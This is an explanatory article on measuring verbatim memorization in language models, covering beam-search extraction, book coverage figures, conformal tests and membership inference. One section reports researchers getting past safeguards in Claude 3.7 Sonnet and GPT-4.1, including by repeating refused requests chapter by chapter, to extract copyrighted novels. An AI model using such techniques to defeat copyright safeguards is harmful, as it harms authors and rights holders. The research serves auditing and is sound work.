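The method uses a form of beam search, which extends several continuations side by side and keeps only the most probable ones after each token. It keeps 20 continuations, tries 40 possible next tokens for each, and finishes with up to 800 complete suffixes. It then adds up the probabilities of the suffixes within five edits of the target text. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

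The search can discard so much because a suffix that passes the 0.1% threshold must consist mostly of the model's most probable tokens. Any other token has a probability of at most 1/2, so ten of them would bring the suffix's probability to 1/1,024 or less, which is under 0.1%. At most nine of the 50 tokens can therefore differ from the most probable one. The search may still drop some near-copies, so the sum is a lower bound. For the *Gatsby* passage it is 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact wording.

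The three methods give quite different results for the same book. The table shows the percentage of overlapping passages that each method extracted from Meta's Llama 2 models. These percentages do not measure coverage.

| Book and model | Greedy, exact | Probabilistic, exact | Probabilistic, up to five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby*, 7B | 0.47 | 1.21 | 1.8 |
| *The Great Gatsby*, 13B | 0.79 | 2.46 | 4.0 |
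| *The Great Gatsby*, 70B | 7.24 | 20.91 | 32.3 |
| Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, 70B | 0.11 | 0.31 | Just above 0.4 |

For the largest model, a greedy test would have missed more than three quarters of the *Gatsby* passages that the near-verbatim search found. The search added 1,606 passages whose probability of exact reproduction was below the threshold. Their near-verbatim probability averaged 8.6%, and many were far above the threshold. The differences from the original were often trivial, such as a space after a dash ("money— that" for "money—that"). Some of these near-copies may be exact copies of another edition, which is a good reason not to rely on exact matching when the auditor has only one edition.

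Like *Gatsby*, *Orlando* is a 1920s novel that was in the training data. A more sensitive method barely changes its score, so the matching rule doesn't explain the gap between the two books. Cooper and colleagues do not establish the cause. Repetition is an obvious candidate, because *Gatsby* is probably quoted and copied online far more often.

If only greedy output is available, allowing a few edits finds many of the passages that exact matching misses. The same paper tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Exact greedy matching found 0.61% of the passages. Allowing up to five edits raised this to 1.62%, about the same as exact probabilistic scoring, while the near-verbatim search found 2.57%. None of these methods detects a paraphrase, a translation, or a fact that the model has retained without the original wording.

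### Two hundred books, fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues ran the sliding window over 200 books from Books3 with 14 open-weight models, in more than 3,000 experiments. They drew 100 of the books at random and picked the other 100 themselves, including works by authors who were suing Meta, well-known titles they suspected were heavily memorized, and some obscure ones. The sample is useful for showing how much memorization varies between books, but it can't be used to estimate what share of Books3 a model has memorized, because half the books were not chosen at random.

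Most models had memorized very little of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized the most, coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, but much higher for some. The next table gives percent coverage for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Each column requires a higher probability than the previous one for a suffix to count.

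| Book | Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
| | Llama 1 65B | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
| | Pythia 12B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| | Llama 1 65B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| | Pythia 12B | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

All three models trained on both books. At the usual threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Harry Potter is about 96.3%. The last column may matter more in practice, because for 43% of the book, someone who supplied the preceding 50 tokens would need at most two attempts on average to get the exact continuation.

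An average over the whole training set can hide extensive memorization of a single book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of random passages drawn from all of Books3, but practically all of *1984*. AI companies have cited low average rates in court to argue that memorization is a rare bug. Those averages are accurate, but an author asking about one book needs the rate for that book.

A model's size doesn't reliably predict how much of a single book it has memorized either. Larger models memorize more overall, but at the 50% threshold Pythia 12B has twice the coverage of *Sandman Slim* that Llama 3.1 70B does, though both figures are tiny. Coverage can also differ widely between models of similar size from different developers. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly drawn books, it was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1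 67B. Meta's newer models had typically memorized more of a given book than its older ones of similar size. Nobody outside the companies can say how many times *The Alchemist* appeared in each model's training data, so the figures don't separate the effect of repetition from that of the training method.

### From passages to a whole book

A model can have high coverage of a book without being able to recite it, because the test gives it 50 tokens of the true text before every suffix. Recovering a book this way would require already having half of it. When a model continues its own output instead, one mistake can lead it away from the text permanently.

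Cooper and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B and the first Harry Potter book. Their prompt was "Mr. and Mrs. D", the beginning of the first sentence. The model generated 50 tokens at a time by beam search. Once the context reached 3,000 tokens, the software dropped the oldest ones, so the context soon held only the model's own output. The researchers intervened only at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to stop, by inserting the number of the next chapter.

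The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a word-by-word comparison in which 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and the marking of italics, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Beam search is deterministic, so the same settings produce the same output again. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that the model's probabilities are so sharply peaked throughout the book that its output keeps following the memorized text.

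This demonstrates memorization very clearly, but it is an extreme case, and Cooper and colleagues don't consider it representative of most of the books they tested. Meta gave the model some further training between pretraining and release, but it isn't a chatbot.

### Models that show only their output

The sliding-window method doesn't work on most commercial models, because an auditor can send a prompt and read the reply but can't see the token probabilities or choose beam search. Chatbots are also trained to answer a message rather than continue it, and their developers add safeguards against reciting copyrighted work.

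In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a simpler procedure on four such models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and asked it to continue word for word. If it reproduced at least 60% of the next few words in one unbroken run, they kept asking it to continue, without supplying any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request, but the researchers first had to overcome safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

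They scored the output by near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that appear in the output in long matching passages and in the right order. Software joins matching runs separated by only a few words, then discards any passage with fewer than 100 matched words. Suppose the output matches a 1,000-word story for 60 words, differs for three, matches for another 70, and much later matches for 90. The first two runs join into a passage with 130 matched words, which counts, but the 90-word run is too short. Recall is therefore 13%, although 220 words matched. The 100-word minimum helps avoid counting coincidental matches, but it also excludes some genuine recall.

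For the first Harry Potter book, the best run with each model gave these results:

| Model | Recall of the book | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of how much the models have memorized. They tuned the settings separately for each model, and changing the settings alone considerably changed the recall for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 4.0% figure for GPT-4.1 depends heavily on refusals. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, after about 3,200 words of near-verbatim text. The researchers recovered more when they started afresh at each chapter and repeated requests that the model had refused, so 4.0% is a minimum.

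The researchers tried thirteen books that were old enough to be in the training data, eleven of them still in copyright, and most runs recovered 10% or less of the book. Harry Potter was again unusual. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced it almost completely, along with *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but its output put the right characters in a similar scene, in different words. The recall score can't show whether the model retained the novel's plot and lost the wording, or learned the plot from summaries and fan sites, which is equally possible.

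As a check, the researchers also tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models were trained. None of the models could continue its opening. This is consistent with the other results coming from memorization and makes lucky guessing an unlikely explanation. But the check used only one book, and because it ended at the opening, it didn't test how the recall score behaves on a long continuation of an unseen novel.

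All these figures describe the services as of late summer 2025, and companies change such systems without notice. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, although the procedure still worked on some of the systems on 9 December. To learn about a current model, an auditor has to run the test again.

### A training document that outsiders had never seen

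In the tests described so far, the tester had the original text. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss recovered a document from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, without having the original. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* reports that he noticed the model producing fragments of what it labelled a "soul_overview". He had seen earlier Claude models invent parts of their system message, the instructions that a developer places at the start of the context, but this text looked unusually specific. According to his account, quoted in Willison (2025), he regenerated the response ten times, and the only deviation was one missing parenthetical remark.

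The text could have been an invention, a copy of something in the context, or recall from the weights. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) quotes Weiss's reasons for thinking it came from the weights. He found the text "too stable to be pure inference" and "too lossy to be runtime injection", meaning that it varied too little for an invention and had too many flaws for a copy from the context. Neither reason is conclusive, because a model can repeat the same invention, especially when sampling involves little randomness, and can also copy imperfectly. Amanda Askell of Anthropic settled the matter by confirming that the text was "based on a real document" and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns from example texts.

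It is harder to establish how close the recovered text was to the original. Ten matching responses show that the model's version was stable, but it could have made the same errors each time. Measuring its accuracy requires the exact document that Anthropic used in training. On 21 January 2026 the company published a "constitution" for Claude, which according to Willison (2026) runs to more than 35,000 tokens. This may be a later version. If so, a sentence that differs from Weiss's text could be either an error of recall or a revision by Anthropic, and a recall percentage would not be reliable. Long passages that match word for word are easier to interpret, because Weiss posted his text weeks before the constitution came out and can't have copied them from it.

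## Deciding whether reproduction proves storage

A model can output a text it has never stored. The text may already be in the prompt, as with the *Star Trek* parody that ChatGPT repeated. The model may also produce it by applying a skill. Morris and colleagues point out that a model that can add will correctly answer a sum it never saw in training. Or the text may be easy to predict, like the end of a stock phrase. Before treating an output as evidence of memorization, an auditor needs to know how readily the same model produces comparable text that it can't have memorized.

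In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the repetition test on the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, asking it to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 from after its training. It repeated 70.1% of the first group exactly and 70.6% of the second. Without the second figure, the first could be mistaken for a very high rate of memorization.

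More careful methods can fail in the same way. In 2024 Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model output it, and they used software to search for such prompts. Cooper and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B, with a slightly relaxed criterion for success. They found a 14-token prompt that produced a 17-token saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take," which the model may well have memorized. But they also found a 22-token prompt that produced a 23-token remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. That prompt was mostly gibberish, with several words of the remark mixed in.

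### Completing a text that was not in the training data

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether removing a text from the training data stops a model from completing it. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it continued with exactly the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 sequences. The researchers deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences, depending on their size.

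The main reason is that deleting exact copies leaves inexact ones. Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one in the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which ran the same experiment on OLMo 2 1B, found that many of the sequences the model completed were software licences and other boilerplate. If one file has "Copyright 2013" and another has "Copyright 2014", a filter that looks for exact matches of 50 tokens removes the first and keeps the second.

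Liu and colleagues also tried a much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of training text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence. A model trained on the remaining text still completed about 1% of the targets. These were mostly patterns a model can continue without having seen the specific text, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had independently composed prose that matched someone else's.

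The researchers then tried to teach models a passage without showing it to them intact. They took passages of about 250 tokens that were too recent to be in the models' training data, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones, at different positions each time. After a little further training on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the passage word for word. Randomly switching letters between capitals and lower case also worked well, because it changes how the software splits the text into tokens. Cutting the passage into chunks surrounded by random tokens mostly failed.

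Morris and colleagues argue more generally that generating a text doesn't prove memorization, because someone who chooses the prompt freely can get a model to output almost anything. They also report that as the training set grows, the rate at which models reproduce training texts falls to the rate for texts held out of training. At that point, an extraction rate alone can't show whether a model has memorized its training texts.

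Cooper and colleagues reply that neither group removed near-duplicates of training text from the sequences it treated as unseen. A model that completes a famous passage after training on a slightly different copy has memorized the passage. They therefore count a text as a member of the training data if the data contain anything within a chosen number of edits of it. They add that the failure of one extraction method doesn't discredit another that has proper controls.

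The reply is right about near-duplicates, but Liu and colleagues had already given much the same explanation. They were criticising the common practice of defining membership by exact overlap, and they found that completion and membership mostly go together. Allowing for a few edits also doesn't deal with the damaged copies, because no single copy came close to the original. The passage would still count as a non-member, although the model had clearly learned it from the training data. This hardly matters in an ordinary audit, because web pages don't usually have half their words replaced at random. But if a developer might have disguised the data on purpose, a model's ability to reproduce a text is good evidence that information about the text is in the weights, and weaker evidence that a recognisable copy was in the training set.

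The result for test texts is itself a matched comparison of training texts with unseen ones. It shows that the average training text may be no easier to extract than an unseen one, but the book tests showed that such an average is weak evidence about a particular book.

### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. It is a conformal test, which means that it judges a result by its rank among comparable results and doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. It has four steps:

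1. Choose matched controls, selecting them in the same way as the text under test (the candidate).
2. Fix the procedure. Before looking at any scores, the auditor settles the model, the prompts, the decoding rule and the score, and decides what false-positive rate is acceptable.
3. Score the candidate and all N controls in exactly the same way.
4. Rank the candidate by counting how many controls score at least as high as it does, and calculate

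p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1).

If p is no larger than the chosen false-positive rate, the auditor claims memorization. Otherwise the auditor makes no claim.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model memorized a newspaper report from 2022. The controls are 999 reports from the same section of the same newspaper, all published after the model's training. The score is the probability of a 50-token suffix, which is easier to read as a codelength, with fewer bits meaning a higher score. The candidate's suffix takes 30 bits. The five highest-scoring controls take 21, 24, 26, 29 and 33 bits, so four of the 999 do at least as well as the candidate:

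p = (1 + 4) / (999 + 1) = 0.005.

An auditor who had chosen a false-positive rate of 0.5% would claim memorization, but one who had chosen 0.1% would not. At 0.5%, a candidate has to take fewer bits than the fifth-best control, which took 33. At 0.1%, it has to take fewer than every control, which means fewer than 21 bits. With 999 controls, p can't be smaller than 0.001, so a stricter rate requires more controls.

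If the model never saw the candidate, and the controls are a true match for it, the candidate is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of landing in the top five is therefore 5 in 1,000. Ties count against the candidate, which can only make false claims rarer.

The test also handles prompts that give the answer away. If the auditor puts each text in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, the controls score as high as the candidate, so the candidate doesn't pass. The first researchers to extract training data from language models noticed in 2021 that prompts could give the answer away, and they dealt with this by using only short prompts. With matched controls, the auditor can use any prompt, as long as the prompts for the controls are produced in the same way.

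### What a small p-value does not establish

The chance that a model never saw a text depends on both the p-value and how common memorization is among the texts the auditor tests, so a p-value of 0.005 does not mean that this chance is 0.5%. Suppose a model has memorized 5 of 1,000 texts, and the auditor tests them all at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The other 995 will produce about five false claims on average. Even if the test finds all five memorized texts, about half of the claims will be wrong.

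The false-positive rate is also an average over all the sets of controls that the auditor might have drawn, so the true rate for a particular set can be higher. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with 5,000 controls and a nominal rate of 0.1%, the true rate exceeds 0.1% for 44% of possible sets. For 95% of all sets, it is at most 0.18%.

The test limits false positives but not false negatives, so a candidate that fails may still be in the model. A pass doesn't show how the text reached the model. If the score allows a few edits, a pass shows only that the model memorized something close to the candidate.

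### Ten tokens and fifty tokens

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B. Their candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, all in the training data, and their controls were 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They gave the model a 50-token prefix from each passage, used greedy decoding, and checked whether the output matched the next 10 tokens, then whether it matched the next 50.

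| Suffix length | Members reproduced | Controls reproduced | False-positive floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 377 (7.54%) | 91 | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 37 (0.74%) | 1 | 0.04% |

The floor is the lowest false-positive rate that these controls can support for the greedy test. It is slightly higher than the share of controls the model reproduced, because the formula adds one to both the count and the total. For 10-token suffixes, the floor is 24% of the reproduction rate for members, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction is no more than the model achieves on text it never saw. Nobody can tell which of the 377 passages make up that quarter.

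For 50-token suffixes, the floor (the rate at which the model reproduces controls) is about 5% of the rate for members. Even that is too high, because it comes from a single reproduced control that turned out to contain text from before the end of training. When that control is excluded, the floor is zero.

Longer suffixes are harder to reproduce, but they separate members from controls much better. The table suggests that the model has memorized about ten times as many short passages as long ones, while scoring by probability suggests the opposite. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needs a probability above 95% to pass, because the model assigns high probability to so many unseen 10-token suffixes. A 50-token suffix needs only about 9 in a million, or 17 bits. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues estimate that 1.06% of members are detectably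 memorized when tested on 10 tokens and 2.64% when tested on 50.

The same method can compare models of different sizes. A larger model predicts all text better, so a rise in raw extraction might reflect only better prediction. Cooper and colleagues set a separate threshold for each size of OLMo 2, this time using only controls they had checked for older text. At a target false-positive rate of 10%, the estimated share of memorized 50-token suffixes rose from 15.8% for the 7B model to 19.8% for 13B and 23.2% for 32B. At the strictest rate, 0.1%, the share was 2.7% for the 7B model and 3.7% for both larger models. Larger models therefore appear to memorize more, though the estimates for 13B and 32B don't differ at the strictest rate.

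### Testing a single novel

The conformal test needs a sample from a larger group of texts, but an author usually wants to know about one book. The book's passages all come from the same source, and they overlap heavily when taken with a sliding window, so the reasoning about ranks no longer holds. For this case, Cooper and colleagues use what they call a census. They score every passage of the book, then every passage of a similar book that the model can't have seen.

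They applied it to Llama 3.1 70B and Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, which is in Books3. The control was Brown's *The Secret of Secrets*, a 2025 novel in the same series, published well after the model's training data ended in December 2023. They scored both books with the same sliding window and sampling settings as in the earlier book tests.

A new book can quote old ones, and a quotation from a famous text may score very high. The researchers therefore removed any of the control's highest-scoring passages that came from earlier sources, but left *The Da Vinci Code* unchanged. They used Claude to search the web for the origin of each passage, one at a time, and a person checked every result before removing anything.

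The threshold is the highest score left in the cleaned control, rounded up to the next power of ten so that no control passage is above it. Here it was 10⁻²¹, or about 70 bits for a suffix, less than half the 150 bits estimated earlier for an unmemorized suffix. Passages above the threshold cover 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

Cooper and colleagues ran the same comparison on three other pairs of books. The last column of the table shows how much of each book still passes when a suffix's probability has to be at least 100,000 times the threshold.

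| Book tested | Later book by the same author | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Almost none |

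*Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, was in Books3 too, yet only one of its overlapping passages scored above the threshold. Its scores look just like those of Finder's later novel. Being in the training data was evidently not enough for the model to memorize the book in a way this test can detect. The result also helps check the method, because if a comparison with a later book by the same author were far too lenient, a good part of *Killer Instinct* should have scored above the threshold as well.

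The census has no false-positive rate, however. Its threshold depends on the best passage in one control book, and a different control could have given a different threshold. The census also can't fully separate memorized wording from knowledge about a famous book. The web is full of summaries of *The Da Vinci Code*, so its plot and characters' names may be easier for a model to predict than those of a novel nobody had written about yet. That could lift some passages just over the threshold, but it is a much less likely explanation for the 55.6% of the book that passes at 10⁻¹⁶, where a whole suffix takes about 53 bits, or roughly one bit per token.

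### Memorized but out of reach

A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ is far more predictable than it would be if the model had never seen the book, but no user will ever see the model produce it by chance. A 95% chance of getting it at least once would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose two conditions for calling a text extractably memorized. Its score must pass a threshold set by matched controls, and some procedure must reproduce it with near certainty within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts, their example of a realistic number, a suffix needs a probability of at least about 1 in 33,000 per attempt for a 95% chance of success.

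By that standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* can be reproduced word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. Another 56% or so of the book passed the word-for-word threshold, so it is memorized, but it is out of reach of random sampling. The earlier book tests used an even stricter threshold of 0.1%, which would have counted at most 12.3% of this novel. That threshold is safe for claiming memorization, but it can miss most of what the model has retained.

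The point at which extraction becomes realistic also depends on the decoding method. Using a beam search that took about as much compute as the one described earlier, the researchers recovered passages covering 10.4% of the novel word for word, and 17.1% when they allowed five edits. Some of these passages, covering 1.8% of the book word for word and 2.3% with edits, had such low probabilities that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed them. As before, all these figures are for prompts of 50 tokens from the book.

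An author could truthfully say that the model has memorized more than two thirds of the novel, while the developer could point out that about an eighth of it can be sampled word for word. Both sides of a lawsuit may quote such figures, so an auditor should report both figures and the number of attempts.

### How the comparison can mislead

If some of the controls were actually in the training data, they raise the threshold and hide memorization. In the Wikipedia experiment, a detailed check found older text in 12 of the 5,000 controls. Removing those 12 raised the estimated share of memorized 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate the controls can support, about 0.02%. A census is even more sensitive to this problem, because a single quotation can set the threshold for the whole book. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's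 "The Raven" and also contains lines from *The Hunger Games*. If the researchers had left those passages in, they might have found almost no memorization.

Researchers look for contamination among the highest-scoring controls, so removing one can only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged. If they remove controls merely because the scores look suspicious, they will produce false positives. An auditor should remove a control only after finding the earlier source, and should publish the list of removals and the results with and without the removed controls.

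Sometimes no unseen text truly matches the candidate. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so an auditor would have to use other unseen mysteries or unseen English prose in general. Cooper and colleagues accept such comparisons if the report describes the controls and limits the claim accordingly. Taking the strictest threshold from several unseen books also helps. The main risk is that the controls are harder to predict than an unseen text like the candidate would be, which makes the threshold too low and the true false-positive rate higher than the nominal one. Controls written after training ended carry some of this risk because they can concern people and events absent from the training data. This may affect the Wikipedia experiment somewhat.

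Reproducing a short passage is weak evidence of storage because many short passages are predictable. When Cooper and colleagues tested a single token of each Wikipedia passage, the model got it right for 65% of members and 58% of controls. At three tokens, the false-positive floor was still about 22%. Cooper and colleagues criticise a measure that Xinyue Liu, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues introduced in 2026, which counts every run of five or more matching words as extracted text. The prompts are detailed summaries of each passage, so they can supply distinctive words that then appear in the output. Liu and colleagues remove runs of five words that the output shares with the prompt, but a model can still assemble a matching run from words scattered through the summary. Without the same test on unseen books, nobody can tell how many matches arose this way.

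Testing many texts produces false claims of memorization even if each test is sound. An auditor who tests 200 unmemorized texts at a false-positive rate of 0.5% should expect one false claim. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk among the texts. To keep the chance of any false claim across 200 texts to at most 5%, the auditor would have to test each text at a false-positive rate of 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 controls. With 999 controls, the auditor could test at most 50 texts this way.

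The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place r with a limit of r × (acceptable share) / (number of texts). The auditor finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and claims memorization for that text and all those before it. Suppose there are 200 texts, the acceptable share is 10%, and the twelfth-smallest p-value is 0.005. The limit for twelfth place is 12 × 0.1 / 200 = 0.006, so this p-value is within it. If no later p-value is within its limit, the auditor claims memorization for 12 texts, and on average at most 10% of such claims will be false.

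Bates and colleagues proved in 2021 that this works even when all the texts share one set of controls, provided that no scores tie and that the unmemorized texts are independent of one another and of the controls. Overlapping passages from one book aren't independent. The procedure also doesn't correct for an auditor who tries several prompts or scores and reports only the smallest p-value. The auditor has to either choose the prompt and score in advance or take the best result for every control as well.

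## Testing for texts that leave a trace but cannot be reproduced

A text can be in the training data and still fail every test described so far. *Killer Instinct* was in Books3, yet its passages scored no better than those of a later novel by the same author. Training on a text usually shortens its codelength at least slightly, even if no realistic number of attempts would make the model output it. Membership inference tests for that small reduction. The auditor needs a copy of the text and, for most methods, the probability the model gives to each token.

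### From low loss to reference models

The simplest test uses the text's loss, which is its average codelength per token. (Researchers usually measure loss in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) If the loss is below some threshold, the auditor calls the text a member of the training data.

Texts differ far more in how predictable they are than in how much training on them changes their codelength. Suppose a physics paper takes 3.2 bits per token in a model that never saw it and 3.1 bits in one that did, while a licence notice that neither model saw takes 0.6 in either. Any threshold that flags the paper as training data also flags the licence. Some tests try to correct for this without a second model. The zlib ratio divides the codelength by the size of the text after ordinary file compression. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, often the lowest 20%,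 because an unseen text is more likely to contain a few very improbable ones.

Subtracting the loss from that of a reference model that never saw the text, as in the earlier formula for memorized bits, gives a better correction. It leaves 0.1 bits per token for the physics paper and about zero for the licence. Even with an ideal reference, two training runs can differ by chance, so the quantity of interest is an average over many runs:

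counterfactual memorization of x = average codelength of x under models trained without x − average codelength of x under models trained with x

Zhang and colleagues introduced this idea in 2023. Other measures of how well a model predicts x can replace codelength. Membership tests are meant to detect this difference in a single model, usually using imperfect references.

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, follows the definition most closely. The auditor trains many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts, so about half of the models have seen any given text. Suppose a text takes 300 bits on average in the models trained without it and 290 in the models trained with it, with a standard deviation of 5 bits in both groups. The tested model needs 292 bits. If both groups follow a bell curve, that result is

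exp((8² − 2²) / (2 × 5²)) ≈ 3.3

times as likely for a member as for a non-member. An auditor who started with even odds would now put the probability of membership at 77%. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, it would still be only about 3%.

### A scaling law for the simple test

Morris and colleagues measured how well the plain loss test works as the training set grows. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that really are members with the share of members that the test flags. In their setting, 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. They fitted this formula:

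F1 = ½ × (1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (r − 33.14))), where r = dataset size / capacity

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. F1 is about 1 for a tiny dataset and falls to 0.5 for a huge one. The August 2025 version of the paper inverts the fraction, printing capacity divided by dataset size. That must be a mistake, because F1 would then approach 1 as the dataset grew, and Morris and colleagues state that it approaches 0.5. The dataset sizes they chose for their check also fit only the form given here.

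For that check, they used the law to choose dataset sizes for two GPT-2 models and then trained the models.

| Parameters | Training sequences | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 171 million | 0.55 | 0.546 |
| 1.5 billion | 77 million | 0.75 | 0.711 |
| 1.5 billion | 19 million | 0.95 | 0.959 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.534 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.657 |
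| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.980 |

The law is accurate near the ends of the curve but less so in the middle, where its prediction is 9 points too high for the smaller model. If the sequences were 64 tokens long, as in the earlier text experiments, the score would fall to 0.55 at only seven training tokens per parameter. Developers now commonly use a hundred or more, and at that ratio the law predicts that the test would do no better than guessing. The law applies only to the loss test and to average texts, so a text that appears many times in the data could still be detectable.

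Membership inference was easier than extraction in all of these text experiments. In some cases, membership inference reached an F1 score of 0.97 even though the models reproduced none of the training sequences. Similarly, much of *The Da Vinci Code* was memorized, but sampling could not recover it.

### Tests that detected the date

Early results on large models looked much better than the law suggests. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) cite AUCs of around 0.8 in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. But researchers had often chosen the two groups by date. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members.

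In 2024 Duan and colleagues found that many tests barely beat guessing when members and non-members came from the same source. The same year, Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers outperformed the membership tests on several published benchmarks without using the language model at all. For example, a page that mentions an event from 2023 can't have been in a dataset from 2017, so a classifier can rule it out from its words alone. The tests' earlier successes on these benchmarks were therefore not evidence that they could detect training.

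Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a benchmark that avoids this problem. They matched texts in OLMo 2's training data with texts outside it on vocabulary, and on date and quality where they could. A classifier that used only the words had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance, so the matching had removed the obvious clues. Of 18 membership tests, the best reached an average AUC of 0.68. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some tests changed by up to 0.42, more than twice the 0.18 by which the best test had beaten chance.

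### Thousands of reference models

These tests may have done badly because they were weak, or because large models retain too little of most texts. Hayes and colleagues tried to find out which by running LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and used 128 reference models for each attack. Doubling this to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

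With one pass over the data and 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model's AUC was only 0.553. Both results are still better than the scaling law's prediction for that ratio, which is no better than guessing. Reference models evidently recover some of the trace that a plain loss threshold misses.

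The attack worked better when the model had seen each text more often. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Texts that came late in training also tended to be easier to detect. But for many individual texts, the attack's result could flip with a different random seed.

Hayes and colleagues then looked at the 1,000 texts with the strongest membership scores in a model with 140 million parameters. Of these, 713 were in the training data, but the model couldn't realistically reproduce any of them. Even for the easiest, it would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of producing the next 50 tokens. A positive membership test therefore doesn't show that the text can be extracted from the model.

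An error rate of 287 in 1,000 is too high to support an accusation about one document. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly finds that LiRA's precision drops well below earlier estimates when developers use standard methods to prevent overfitting and few of the candidate texts were in the training data. LiRA's scores are still useful for deciding which texts to examine first.

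### One model with and without a document

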